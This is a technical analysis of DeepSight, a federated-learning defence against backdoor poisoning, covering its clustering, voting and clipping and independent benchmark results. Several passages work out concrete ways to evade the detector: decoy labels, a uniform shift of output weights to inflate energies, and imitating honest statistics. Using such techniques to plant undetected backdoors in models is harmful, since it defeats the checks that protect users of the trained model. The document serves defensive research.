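HDBSCAN is harder to trick than algorithms that form a fixed number of clusters. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when the number is fixed, an attacker can submit at least that many different kinds of malicious model, and one kind will probably share a cluster with honest clients. Rieger and colleagues demonstrated this with the k-means algorithm set to form two clusters. When five of 25 malicious clients submitted random models, k-means failed to separate the other 20 from the honest clients, but HDBSCAN separated all three kinds.

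The server groups the clients three times by division differences, once by normalized update energies, and once by the angles between their updates to the output layer's biases. In the last grouping, the distance between two clients is 1 minus the cosine of the angle, so it ranges from 0 for updates in the same direction to 2 for updates in opposite directions.

Some differences between clients show up in one measure but not in another. Take three classes, a global model that gives each a probability of 1/3, and clients that change only their biases. A client with only label 1 changes them by (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). A client with no label 1 and equal amounts of the other two changes them by (−0.33, 0.17, 0.17). Both have normalized update energies of (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), because squaring removes the signs, but their angle distance is 2, the maximum. Two clients with the same mix of labels but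 different kinds of photos could have identical bias updates and differ only in their weights or output probabilities. Of the three measures, only division differences directly reflect changes in the hidden layers.

The server can't simply average the three kinds of distance, because ratios can run into the hundreds while an angle distance never exceeds 2. It therefore averages the 0-or-1 distances from the five groupings, which record only whether two clients shared a group:

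$$D = \frac{1}{3}\left(D_{\text{angle}} + D_{\text{energy}} + \frac{D_{\text{seed 1}} + D_{\text{seed 2}} + D_{\text{seed 3}}}{3}\right).$$

The division differences have a third of the weight in $D$, and each seed has a ninth. $D$ is at most 1/3 if the angles and energies both put two clients together, and at least 2/3 if both separate them. The division differences therefore matter most when only one of the other two measures puts the clients together, because they can then move $D$ anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3.

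A sixth run of HDBSCAN, on these combined distances, produces the final groups. The published algorithm does not specify the minimum group size or how to handle ungrouped clients. Treating each ungrouped client as a group of one is probably better than putting them all in one group, because then an unusual honest client would be judged together with unrelated outliers, possibly including attackers.

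Yu and colleagues criticise defences that run HDBSCAN on model parameters, because distances between such long lists of numbers separate malicious clients poorly. They reduce each model to 19 summary statistics plus 29 for each layer before grouping. The criticism applies less to DeepSight, which uses only the output layer and the output probabilities, although most of a keyboard client's 50,000 division differences concern words that the client never typed.

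### The one-third vote

The server removes an entire group if it has flagged at least a third of the group's clients, and otherwise keeps the entire group.

The server keeps or removes a group of similar clients as a whole, depending on whether the share it has flagged is below or above a third. In a group of ten, it keeps all ten if it has flagged three, but if it has flagged four, it removes all ten, including the six without a flag. Rieger and colleagues set the limit at a third instead of a half because they expect the server to miss malicious clients more often than it flags honest ones.

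Voting can correct many individual mistakes. Suppose the count has a 60% chance of flagging a malicious client and a 5% chance of flagging an honest one, and the mistakes are independent. The server would then have a 94.5% chance of removing a group of ten attackers and about a 0.1% chance of removing a group of ten honest clients.

But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the clients in a group have similar data. If one attacker's count is slightly too high to trigger a flag, the others' counts probably are too. This seems to have happened in the test on a smart-home gateway, where most malicious models had counts slightly above the cut-off of 29 and the filter caught none of them.

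The vote also depends on whether the grouping keeps attackers and honest clients apart. Even if the server flags every attacker in a mixed group and no honest clients, the attackers stay in when honest clients outnumber them by more than two to one. If all 100 clients were in one group, the server would keep 25 attackers despite flagging them. With 40 attackers, it would remove all 100 clients, including the 60 honest ones.

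An attacker could try to cause such a merger by giving some malicious clients very little poisoned data, so that they link the honest group to the heavily poisoned one. When Rieger and colleagues tried this, the filter still rejected most of the malicious clients.

### Clipping at the median length

The server then clips the remaining updates to the round's median length. Rieger and colleagues include the rejected updates when they calculate this median because they assume that most of the clients in the round are honest, and an honest majority keeps the median within the range of honest lengths.

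Suppose seven updates have lengths of 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 30. The limit is the median, 5, so if the update of length 30 passes the filter, the server multiplies it by 0.17. The server also shortens the updates of length 6 and 8, which may well be honest, and this reduces their influence on the global model. Almost half of all updates are longer than the median in any round, so clipping always affects some honest clients if most clients are honest. It probably affects clients with unusual data most, because the global model fits their data badly and their updates have to change it more.

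Yu and colleagues set the limit to the average of the medians from all rounds so far. This makes the limit steadier, but also looser as honest updates get shorter. If the medians of four rounds are 10, 8, 6 and 4, their limit in the fourth round is 7, while DeepSight's is 4.

DeepSight treats the last round of training differently. The server clips all the updates, including the rejected ones, averages each group separately, and sends every client its own group's model. If the grouping is right, attackers who get past the filter can poison only each other's models. But a small group gets a final model based on only a few clients' latest training, and any honest client that shares a group with attackers is more exposed than before. The paper does not specify which model goes to clients that the server did not select for the last round.

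### Concentrated honest data and scattered poison

In the toy model, an honest client with 80% of its data in one class has the same count as a heavily poisoned client. A share of about a third is enough to reduce the count to 1. The method would therefore flag a hospital that mostly treats one of ten diseases if the other hospitals treat all ten.

Grouping doesn't necessarily protect the hospital. If it is the only one of its kind, it forms a group of one, the flagged share is 100%, and the server rejects it. If five hospitals share the same speciality, they form a group in which every member is flagged, and the server rejects all five. The hospital is safe only if the server groups it with enough clients that have more varied labels, so better grouping can make the server more likely to reject it by mistake.

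The restaurant reviewer is less likely to be wrongly judged backdoored. Even at forty times a day, "delicious" is a small part of what the reviewer types, and training on the many other words also changes the output layer.

The result depends on how concentrated a client's labels are compared with everyone else's. If every client has only one label, every count is about 1, half the median is 0.5, and the server flags nobody, not even the attackers. Rieger and colleagues found this when they tested the case, though the later layers still stopped the attack.

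An attacker can also exploit the count by making the labels more varied. In the toy model, splitting the poison between two target labels raises the count from 1 to 10. With a word predictor, the attacker would need many more target labels if honest clients' counts are in the hundreds.

Clipping is supposed to weaken each backdoor when an attacker trains several at once. If each backdoor requires changes to different parameters, an update with $k$ equally strong backdoors is $\sqrt{k}$ times as long as an update with one. After clipping to a fixed length, four backdoors would each be half as strong as a single one. Rieger and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained several backdoors at once. The filter let more of them through, but clipping became more effective.

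However, the extra labels don't have to be as strong as the main one. In a ten-class model, a label counts if its energy is at least 32% of the largest. If the attacker adds five decoy labels at this level, the count rises to 6, above the cut-off of 5. If energy and length grow in proportion, the update becomes only $\sqrt{1 + 5 \times 0.1} = 1.22$ times as long, and the main backdoor keeps 82% of its strength.

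An attacker can exploit the formulas even more easily by adding the same small numbers to the weights of every output neuron. For any input, this changes every raw score by the same amount. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the model's outputs stay the same and the backdoor works as before, but every neuron's energy goes up.

The client in the table with a poisoned-data rate of 50% has energies of 0.99 and 0.19. If each of its output neurons had 100 further weights that training left unchanged, adding 0.002 to each of these weights would raise the energies to 1.19 and 0.39. The smaller energy would then be 33% of the larger, and the count would rise from 1 to 10. The output layer's update would become less than 1% longer, because energy is a sum of absolute values and length is the square root of a sum of squares, so many tiny changes add a lot to the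 energy but little to the length.

The uniform shift would not change the division differences or the angles between bias updates. But however well HDBSCAN separates the attacker's group from the others, the group is not removed unless it is flagged. Rieger and colleagues tested adding random noise to malicious models, which failed as an attack, but they don't report testing a uniform shift. The shift would work less well on some models. In the word predictor that Dao and colleagues used, the output weights also represent the input words, so shifting them would change the model's behaviour. With 50,000 output neurons, the shift would also add much more to the length of the update.

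### Why the count fails with two classes

If a model has only two classes, the count cannot flag anyone who trains normally. The two probabilities add up to 1, and so do the two entries of the correct label. The derivative of the loss with respect to the second score is therefore

$$p_2 - \mathbb{1}[y=2] = (1 - p_1) - (1 - \mathbb{1}[y=1]) = -\left(p_1 - \mathbb{1}[y=1]\right),$$

which is the derivative for the first score with the opposite sign. The biases share these derivatives, and for the weights gradient descent multiplies them by features that are the same for both neurons. Every training step therefore changes the two neurons by equal and opposite amounts, even if the hidden layers train as well.

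The rest is arithmetic:

1. The absolute changes are equal, so $E_1 = E_2$.
2. Both normalized update energies are 1/2.
3. The threshold is $\max(0.01, 1/2) \times 1/2 = 1/4$, and both classes exceed it.
4. Every client has a count of 2, so half the median is 1 and the server flags nobody.

This is true for any mix of labels, even if all of a client's samples are poisoned. Using momentum or Adam (an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter) does not change this, because both treat opposite derivatives symmetrically. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, can make the energies unequal, but a client's count would drop to 1 only if one energy fell to 71% of the other.

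The normalized update energies also become useless for grouping, since every client has the same pair of values. The angles between bias updates can show only which of the two labels was more common in a client's data than the model predicted. The division differences might still separate attackers from honest clients. But without flags the server keeps every group, so clipping and averaging are the only protection.

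Two-class tasks are common. Dao and colleagues' benchmark includes one, in which a model labels tweets as positive or negative. Without a defence, the attack success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. They did not test DeepSight on this task. In Rieger and colleagues' intrusion detection experiments, honest models for one device had an average of 57 threshold exceedings, so the output layer must have at least 57 neurons, even though the detector seems to answer a yes-or-no question.

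Some two-class models have just one output neuron, which gives the probability of "yes". That neuron's normalized update energy and the threshold are both 1, so every client has a count of 0 and the median is 0. The published algorithm flags counts equal to half the median, so a server following it would reject every client, while a server following the paper's text would flag none.

With three classes, the count still misses a backdoor that turns one class into another in a well-trained model. The two classes involved have nearly equal energies, so the count is 2, but if honest clients have a count of 3, the cut-off is 1.5. With four classes and an honest count of 4, the cut-off is 2, and the server catches the attacker only if it follows the algorithm rather than the text. With five classes, a count of 2 is low enough for the server to catch the attacker under either version.

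## What the method's authors tested and found

Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight on word prediction, malware detection in household devices' traffic, and two image datasets. In nearly every test, the attack success rate fell to zero or close to it. The evidence for division differences is much weaker, because they are one of several parts of DeepSight and performed worst when used alone.

### The experiments

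For word prediction, they used Reddit posts from November 2017 and treated each user with 150 to 500 posts as a client. Ten of the 100 clients in a round were malicious.

For the detector, they combined three collections of normal traffic from homes and offices with traffic from five devices infected with the Mirai malware. The detector learns what normal traffic from one type of device looks like and flags the rest. The backdoor makes it accept Mirai traffic as normal. Each device type had 15 to 200 simulated clients. By default, a quarter of the clients were malicious, and half of their data was Mirai traffic. Most of the detailed results are for a smart weather station with 100 clients.

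In this task, the main accuracy measures only the share of normal traffic that the detector accepts, and the attack success rate is the share of malware traffic it accepts. A detector that accepted everything would score 100% on both, so a high main accuracy means little unless the attack success rate is low.

The image tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), with 20 malicious clients out of 100. For MNIST, the trigger was a white rectangle on the left of the image and the target label was "0".

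The attack was usually "constrain-and-scale", which comes from Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Each malicious client minimises

$$L' = \alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

and then scales up its update. The first term is the ordinary training loss on normal and poisoned samples. The second penalises the local model for looking unusual, for example for moving far from the global model. With the default $\alpha$ of 0.7, the client gives 30% of the weight to looking normal.

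### Results for the whole defence

The table gives attack success and main accuracy for the two main tasks. Without an attack, the main accuracy was 22.6% for words and 100% for devices.

| Defence | Words: attack success | Words: main accuracy | Devices: attack success | Devices: main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 100% | 22.6% | 100% | 84.0% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 22.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
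| FLGuard | 0% | 21.7% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 22.6% | 0% | 100% |

DeepSight excluded every malicious client and no honest one in either task. Krum did far worse, with a precision of 9.1% in the word task and 24.2% in the device task. Only 9 and 24 of the 99 clients it dropped were attackers, so the one model it kept was an attacker's in both tasks.

FLGuard also stopped both attacks, so DeepSight's advantage is that it kept more honest clients. FLGuard's precision on device traffic was 59.5%, meaning it removed 17 honest clients along with the 25 attackers.

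DeepSight did equally well against five different trigger sentences and twelve kinds of Mirai traffic. In a run without an attack, it slowed training slightly at first and then reached about the same accuracy as plain averaging.

With the defence, attack success was 0% on all 24 device types. On three of them it was also 0% without a defence, so the defence had no successful attack to stop. One of the three is the weather station, where attack success without a defence was 100% in the other tests. Rieger and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

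The filter let attackers through on six of the 24 device types. With the default setting, in which a quarter of the clients were malicious, it missed more than half of the attackers on a Nest camera and a TP-Link plug. It excluded honest clients on only one device type, a motion sensor, where its precision was 92.6%.

Average main accuracy was 96.5% with DeepSight and 97.2% without it. For a LiFx light bulb, however, it was 83.7% with DeepSight and 100% without it, so the defended detector would raise a false alarm on about one in six normal samples. DeepSight may not account for the whole drop, because the undefended detector had learned to accept malware and may have become more likely to accept any sample.

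### Division differences on their own

The most useful experiment for judging the division differences is an ablation in which Rieger and colleagues tested the parts of the filter separately. They turned each of the three grouping measures into a separate filter that treats the main group of clients as honest and rejects the rest as outliers. They also tested the count of threshold exceedings without grouping. The table shows each part's recall (the share of attackers it caught) in 10 of the 20 settings.

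| Setting | Division differences | Angles | Update energies | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather station, 50% poisoned data | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weather station, 10% poisoned data | 63.3% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Weather station, very low learning rate | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weather station, attackers imitate honest division differences | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weather station, several evasion techniques at once | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
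| Smart plug, 10% poisoned data | 100% | 0% | 100% | 36.7% |
| Smart plug, 50% poisoned data | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Camera, 10% poisoned data | 100% | 16.7% | 100% | 50% |
| Camera, 50% poisoned data | 56.7% | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Reddit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The complete defence caught every attacker in all 20 settings. The division differences caught every attacker in 11 settings and none in four, two of which were on Reddit. They worked on the weather station when the attackers trained for 1 or 15 passes, when 45% of clients were malicious, when the global model was untrained, and when the attackers planted three backdoors at once.

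The failure at a very low learning rate fits the earlier point that short updates keep the ratios close to 1. The camera results are harder to explain. More poisoned data should push a malicious client's ratios further from those of honest clients, but the division differences detected 100% of attackers at a poisoned-data rate of 10%, 56.7% at 50% and 80% at 80%. Rieger and colleagues do not discuss this.

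Normalized update energies caught every attacker in every setting, so the division differences never caught an attacker that the energies missed in this experiment. Recall alone does not show whether the division differences are useful, however, because a filter that rejected every client would also have a recall of 100%. Rieger and colleagues do not give the precision of the separate parts, so the energies may have rejected many honest clients in some of these settings.

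The division differences look most useful on the smart plug and the camera at a poisoned-data rate of 10%. Grouping clients by angle missed most or all of the attackers there, while grouping them by division differences caught them all. If attackers and honest clients were in the same group by angle but in different groups by the other two measures, the combined distance between them would be 2/3. Without the division differences, it would be the average of 0 and 1, or 1/2. HDBSCAN might well separate them at 1/2 too, if the attackers were much closer to one another.

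Rieger and colleagues do not report repeating their tests with the division differences removed from the full defence, which would show whether the defence needs them. This matters in practice because the measure is slow, and dropping it would cut the defence's running time in word prediction from six minutes a round to about 20 seconds.

### Why they failed on Reddit

According to Rieger and colleagues, the division differences failed on Reddit because honest users write about very different things, while the attackers all train on the same sentence. The honest models therefore differed widely and the poisoned ones were very similar, so the clustering classed the poisoned models as the majority and the honest ones as outliers.

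Ten clients out of 100 can look like a majority because HDBSCAN groups clients by density. Suppose any two honest clients are a distance of 5 apart, and any two attackers 0.5. As the algorithm lowers its distance limit below 5, the honest clients all drop out as outliers. The ten attackers stay linked until the limit reaches 0.5, so they form the only lasting group. A server that kept only this group would average just the ten backdoored models. This is worse than having no defence, because the attackers would then make up only a tenth of the average.

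The same grouping would be close to ideal inside DeepSight. The server would flag the ten attackers for their low counts and remove their group. Honest clients would be alone or in small groups, and most would stay because their counts were high. The division differences could therefore have a recall of zero in the ablation and still be useful in DeepSight, by grouping the attackers together and keeping honest clients out of their group.

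However, the recall would also be zero if the division differences had grouped the attackers with honest clients, which is probably what happened on the weather station when the attackers imitated honest ratios. The two cases have opposite implications for DeepSight, and recall alone cannot distinguish them. A list of which clients shared a group would show which case occurred, but Rieger and colleagues give only their explanation.

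The angle and energy measures detected all ten attackers on the same data, so honest clients may have looked more alike by those measures than by ratios. That would fit, since ratios magnify small changes in the probabilities of unlikely words, such as the orchid writer's botanical terms.

### What the filter caught and what clipping stopped

The attack success rate can be 0% even when the filter misses attackers. Rieger and colleagues varied the poisoned-data rate on the weather station from 5% to 100%. The filter caught none of the 25 attackers at 5% and missed six at 8% and 10%. The grouping had put the missed attackers with honest clients, and the attackers' counts also looked normal. The attack still failed at every rate because clipping and averaging were enough to suppress such weak backdoors.

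In the ablation, DeepSight catches every attacker on the same device at a rate of 10%, which contradicts the six misses. The two figures may come from different runs. Recalls such as 63.3% correspond to whole numbers of clients if there were 30 attackers, but not 25.

Another experiment distinguishes the layers' effects more clearly. The attackers tried to plant one to thirteen backdoors at once, each for a different phase of Mirai's activity, with a poisoned-data rate of 65%. The table gives attack success after ten rounds, averaged over nine device types.

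| Backdoors at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Clipping only | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Filtering only | 0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The filter provided nearly all the protection against a single backdoor, with clipping adding little, but the filter alone was almost useless against thirteen. Rieger and colleagues write in an appendix that filtering is still effective against four backdoors, but it reduced attack success only from 41.7% to 30.4%.

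With three backdoors, filtering alone left 41.5% and clipping alone left 31.2%, but the two together left 0.6%. That is less than one would expect from two layers that each remove only part of an attack. The filter may remove some attackers and leave too few to overcome clipping, which would partly explain the result. The separate group models that DeepSight sends out after the last round may also contribute.

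On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 100% to 0% and main accuracy stayed at 92.2%, the same as without an attack. But the filter removed nobody. Rieger and colleagues report that 80% of the accepted clients were honest, which is also the share among all 100 clients. If the filter had removed $m$ attackers and $h$ honest clients, this would require

$$\frac{80-h}{100-m-h} = 0.8,$$

which simplifies to $h = 4m$. The filter must have removed either four honest clients for every attacker or no one at all. Their table has a dash in place of the precision, and precision is undefined only if the filter excluded no clients. All 20 attackers therefore got through, and clipping, averaging and perhaps the separate models of the last round stopped the backdoor.

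The same reasoning applies to a second CIFAR-10 test, in which each client had images of only one class. The share of honest clients among those accepted was again 80%, the paper reports a dash instead of a precision figure, and attack success fell from 100% to 0%. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSight did not detect the malicious models in this test. They present it as a strength that no honest client was wrongly excluded, but a filter that excludes no clients will always achieve this.

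Among the image tests that report what the filter did, it worked only on MNIST. There, the filter excluded exactly the 20 attackers, and attack success fell from 96.3% to 0.3%. (The rate was 0.4% without an attack, because the model sometimes mistakes other digits for a 0.) But the attack was crude. It reduced the undefended model's main accuracy from 95.7% to 58.9%, which any operator able to measure accuracy would notice. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced it from 92.2% to 84.1%. Rieger and colleagues require their attacker to leave normal performance intact, and both attacks violate that requirement.

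Clipping may also be less reliable than it appears in these tests, because a preset limit did little against the prolonged attack in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues.

### Attacks aimed at DeepSight

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. They found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works, and that over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Rieger and colleagues did well on both counts, since their main tests used text and network traffic and they designed several attacks specifically against DeepSight.

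Rieger and colleagues tested the attack mentioned earlier, in which malicious clients imitate honest division differences. These clients calculated the division differences of an average of all the honest models, which attackers cannot see under the threat model, and penalised their own models for being far from those values. The attack ran for ten rounds with eleven values of $\alpha$ and never got past the full defence.

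In another experiment, the attackers froze the output layer and trained only the hidden layers. Their models never learned the backdoor, even with a poisoned-data rate of 90% and up to 100,000 passes over the data, so there was nothing to detect. This is surprising, since the hidden layers were free to change, and it may not hold for larger networks. If the attack had worked, it could have been the best test of the division differences, because only they would still carry information. When no output-layer parameter changes, every update energy is zero, the normalized energies are 0/0, and the bias updates have no direction to compare.

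Two attacks targeted the clustering. The first added random noise to the malicious models. It failed at all 36 noise levels, and the strongest noise also damaged the backdoor. The second was meant to fill the gap between honest and malicious clients by raising the poisoned-data rate gradually from 5% to 20% across the 80 malicious clients, out of 200 in total. DeepSight accepted 19 of the malicious clients and rejected the other 61. It rejected no honest clients, and attack success stayed at 0%.

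Rieger and colleagues also tried two attacks from other researchers. One was a distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client trains on only part of the trigger. On Reddit, one group of attackers trained the model to predict "delicious" four words after "pasta", and the other trained it to predict "delicious" two words after "astoria". The attack's success rate was 64.5% without a defence and zero with DeepSight, which detected every attacker.

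This test was probably easier than the attack's reputation suggests. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) argue in *SoK*, another review, that the reported strength of distributed attacks comes mainly from using more attackers. In their experiments with image triggers, adding attackers raised attack success by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. When they kept the number of attackers the same and tuned both versions equally, splitting the trigger changed attack success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. On Reddit, the split attack was weaker than the ordinary one, which succeeded 100% of the time without a defence.

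Lian and colleagues also found that models trained on pieces of a trigger often respond to a single piece. The most effective piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's success rate. A defence should therefore be tested against individual pieces too, but Rieger and colleagues report only one success rate for the attack.

The second outside attack, from *Attack of the Tails*, targets unusual images that the model classifies correctly but with little confidence. It lasted 150 of 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10. DeepSight reduced its success rate from 53.1% to 7.1%, which is below the 11.2% that ordinary mistakes produced without an attack. But main accuracy was 80.5% with DeepSight and 86.5% without a defense. These accuracies are hard to compare because accuracy without any attack was even lower, at 77.5%. The three models were probably at different stages of training.

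All of these tests have a common weakness, which is that the people who built the defence also chose the attacks. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning, not including DeepSight, and found that about 40% used only simple attacks. They recommend testing each defence against attacks tailored to damage it as much as possible. Rieger and colleagues tailored their attacks to one component at a time, but they argue that an attacker would have to evade all three grouping measures at once.

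They came closest to testing that with a combined attack, listed in the ablation as "several evasion techniques at once". It used 40% malicious clients, a poisoned-data rate of 20%, three passes over the data and a heavy penalty on unusual division differences. The division differences caught only 20% of the attackers, while the angles, the energies and the count each caught them all. But the attackers had not tried to imitate the angles or energies of honest clients.

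Angles and energies should be easier to imitate than division differences, because both can be calculated directly from a client's own output layer, without running the model on thousands of random inputs. An attacker could first train an honest model on clean data, record its angles and energies, and then penalise the backdoored model for departing from them. This might weaken the backdoor enough for clipping to stop it, as Rieger and colleagues would predict, but they did not test this attack. Rieger and two other DeepSight authors later worked with Krauß and others on CrowdGuard. They compared it with six other defences on CIFAR-10, including Krum and FoolsGold, and with BaFFLe in a separate experiment, but not with DeepSight.

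## Independent tests, and honest clients with unusual data

The evidence for DeepSight described so far comes from Rieger and colleagues. Other researchers have since tested the complete defence, and their results disagree widely. On the same set of photos, one group found that it caught 10% of attackers, while another group's figures imply 88% or more. None of these tests measured the effect of the division differences separately.

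### DeepSight in the BackFed benchmark

Dao and colleagues built BackFed to test attacks and defences from different papers under the same conditions. Their photo test uses CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and the server draws 10 clients at random in each round. The labels are moderately skewed ($\alpha = 0.5$). The global model first trained for 2,000 rounds without attackers and reached 74% accuracy. The attack then lasted 300 rounds, and the attack success rate is the average over the last 30.

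The second test uses FEMNIST, a collection of 805,263 handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, divided among the clients by writer. The table gives DeepSight's results from the 2025 version of the benchmark, on both datasets and for five kinds of trigger. The abstract of the 2026 conference version still reports that "several popular methods achieve limited performance", but gives no numbers for DeepSight.

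| Trigger | Photos: precision | Photos: recall | Photos: attack success | Photos: attack success, no defence | Handwriting: precision | Handwriting: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% | 58.1% | 93.7% |
| Patch split among attackers | 11.4% | 16.6% | 24.3% | 37.8% | 59.8% | 93.7% |
| Rare images | 5.4% | 7.7% | 49.7% | 46.6% | 38.0% | 56.7% |
| Optimized patch | 1.3% | 2.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 56.5% | 93.7% |
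| Trigger generated by a network | 1.2% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 7.8% | 31.4% |

On photos, DeepSight did worse than chance. About a third of rounds happen to contain no attacker. Precision and recall cover only the other rounds, in which an average of 1.5 of the 10 clients are malicious, so a server that excluded clients at random would have a precision of about 15%. With the fixed patch, DeepSight's precision was 6.7%.

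If the percentages are totals over all these rounds, the server rejected about 25% of honest clients but only 10% of malicious ones, which raised the attackers' share of the remaining clients from 15% to about 17%. This may be why the attack succeeded more often with DeepSight (68.2%) than without any defence (58.2%), although the benchmark doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so some of the gap could be chance. Clipping alone, with a preset limit, lowered the success rate to 48.9%. DeepSight also clips, so its filter may have cancelled out the benefit.

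Dao and colleagues also measured false alarms in rounds without attackers, where DeepSight excluded 25.6% of clients. The figure appears in an appendix on handwriting, in a table that doesn't name its dataset, but it almost certainly comes from the photo test. The photo results imply a rate of 25%, while the handwriting results would imply about 12% if the same share of clients was malicious. BackdoorIndicator's figure in the same table, 99.1%, also fits the photo test, where it rejected nearly every client, but not the handwriting test, where it caught fewer than half of the attackers.

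Optimized triggers almost completely escaped detection on photos. Such a trigger already works fairly well on the current global model, and once the attack succeeds on every triggered image, the poisoned samples add almost nothing to the malicious client's update. Most of the update then comes from the client's normal photos, so the client looks like an honest one with somewhat less data. This explanation follows from the loss derivative. Dao and colleagues did not measure it, but it fits the recall of 1.2%. All six detectors in the benchmark failed to stop the network-generated trigger on photos.

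The handwriting results are much better. DeepSight had the highest precision and recall of the six detectors for every trigger except the network-generated one. Its recall was the same for three triggers (93.7%), perhaps because the same clients took part in the same rounds each time and the misses depended on which other clients were in the round.

An optimized patch did not help the attacker hide on handwriting. Without a defence, it succeeded only about 60% of the time, compared with 97% on photos, so the model still had something to learn from the poisoned samples. Dao and colleagues attribute the weaker attack to the small grayscale images, which leave less room to optimize a trigger. They give no attack success rates for DeepSight on handwriting, so it isn't clear how much damage the filter prevented. It prevented almost none from the split patch, which succeeded only 0.2% of the time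 without a defence.

By contrast, Multi-Krum did better on photos. With the fixed patch, its precision and recall were both 83% on photos and 26.3% on handwriting, even though the experimenters gave it the number of attackers in each round. A server operator who chose a defence from the photo results alone would have picked the wrong one for handwriting.

### Why photos and handwriting gave such different results

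The two datasets differ in several ways, and the benchmark reports DeepSight at only one setting for each, so its results can't show which difference mattered.

Label skew could cause the method to miss attackers. If 100 clients divide the photos of ten classes with $\alpha = 0.5$, about 60% of them have one class that makes up more than a third of their data, and about 15% have one that makes up more than half. Attackers in the benchmark poisoned 20 of every 64 samples, or 31%, so the target label is no more dominant in a malicious client's data than the most common class is in a typical honest client's data. In the toy model of how many times a client exceeds the threshold, a share of about a third was enough to reduce an honest client's count to 1. Most honest counts would then be low, and so would the median. Because the detection limit is half the median, hardly any attacker would fall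 below it.

Handwriting is different because most people write the same letters and digits in roughly the same proportions. Honest clients should therefore have high counts, and a malicious client should stand out. All of this is inference, since Dao and colleagues did not run DeepSight on photos with evenly distributed labels.

*BackDFL* (2026) comes closer to a test. It is a benchmark for decentralized federated learning, in which clients exchange models directly instead of through a server. It includes DeepSight and compares evenly distributed labels with skewed ones on CIFAR-10 and on photos of traffic signs. Skew increased attack success against DeepSight, but by less than against Multi-Krum and some other defences that depend on honest updates being similar. Under skew, attacks still succeeded more often against DeepSight than against FLAME. Because the increase for DeepSight was modest,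 skew is less likely to explain the whole gap between photos and handwriting. The comparison with server-based systems isn't exact, since a participant in a decentralized system sees fewer models than a server would.

The number of classes could also matter, though several results suggest it isn't the main explanation. With 62 classes, a class counts as a threshold exceeding if its energy reaches 13% of the client's largest, while with ten classes it must reach 32%. Honest clients can also have counts of up to 62, which leaves more room below the median. But in tests by Rieger and colleagues, the filter worked perfectly on MNIST, which has only ten classes. In the SafeFL paper, Dou and colleagues compared DeepSight with other detectors. When attackers scaled their updates, DeepSight classified 88% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10, 80% on FEMNIST and 81% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.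 When attackers split the trigger, the figures were 88%, 94% and 87%. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with the number of classes under either attack.

A round of ten clients is also small for a method based on grouping, because with one or two attackers there is often no group of attackers to find. However, Rieger and colleagues had 100 clients in a round, 20 of them malicious, and their filter still excluded nobody on CIFAR-10, so larger rounds alone would probably not solve the problem.

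The remaining difference is that photos are harder to classify. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty directly on nine defences, not including DeepSight. The defences did slightly worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has as many images but a tenth of the classes. They failed in almost all cases on CINIC-10, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images and more variety among them. They also failed more often with a larger network. Most of the defences succeeded on FEMNIST, and Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the task is easier.

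They attribute this to honest clients' models moving in less consistent directions on a hard task. DeepSight should have a related problem. In the BackFed test, the global model was wrong on about a quarter of the photos, so honest training still produced large errors and large changes in the output layer, which make a backdoor easier to miss. Task difficulty and label skew together seem to best explain the poor results on photos, but confirming this would require an experiment on DeepSight that varies one at a time.

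### Honest clients that look backdoored

Ye and colleagues set out to find which differences between honest clients confuse defences. They had 100 clients, of which 25 took part in each round, and used an attack that splits the trigger among the malicious clients. They simulated six kinds of difference in the data:

- Each client has only two or three labels.
- Clients have different shares of each label, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution.
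- The images of some clients contain more random noise than those of others.
- Each client has the handwriting of different people.
- Clients have the same mix of labels but different amounts of data.
- Each client has the loan records of one US state, which differ in several ways at once.

A defence passed if it kept attack success below 20% and cost no more than 3% in accuracy.

Noise in the images made almost no difference. Unequal amounts of data impaired FLAME, CrowdGuard and FreqFed, which compares updates after converting them to frequencies. Clients with very little data overfit, which makes an honest client's outputs erratic. A malicious client with little data also learns less of the backdoor, so it looks more ordinary. Label skew impaired detection the most, and the effect grew as the skew increased.

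CrowdGuard and FLShield are the most informative of the nine for judging division differences, because both compare what models compute on given inputs. Both use clients' real data as inputs, which should be an advantage over the noise DeepSight uses. Yet among the settings with unequal photo data, CrowdGuard passed only the one with noisy images. Attacks succeeded against it more than 90% of the time under label skew and unequal amounts of data. FLShield passed in most settings but failed when label skew was severe ($\alpha = 0.1$ or two labels per client), with attack success above 93%.

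Ye and colleagues attribute CrowdGuard's failure to how an honest model behaves on classes that were rare in its training data. A model trained mostly on one label tends to assign that label to other inputs too, much as a backdoored model favours its target label. When a validator's own data have a different mix of labels, both models look biased and the validator cannot tell which one is backdoored.

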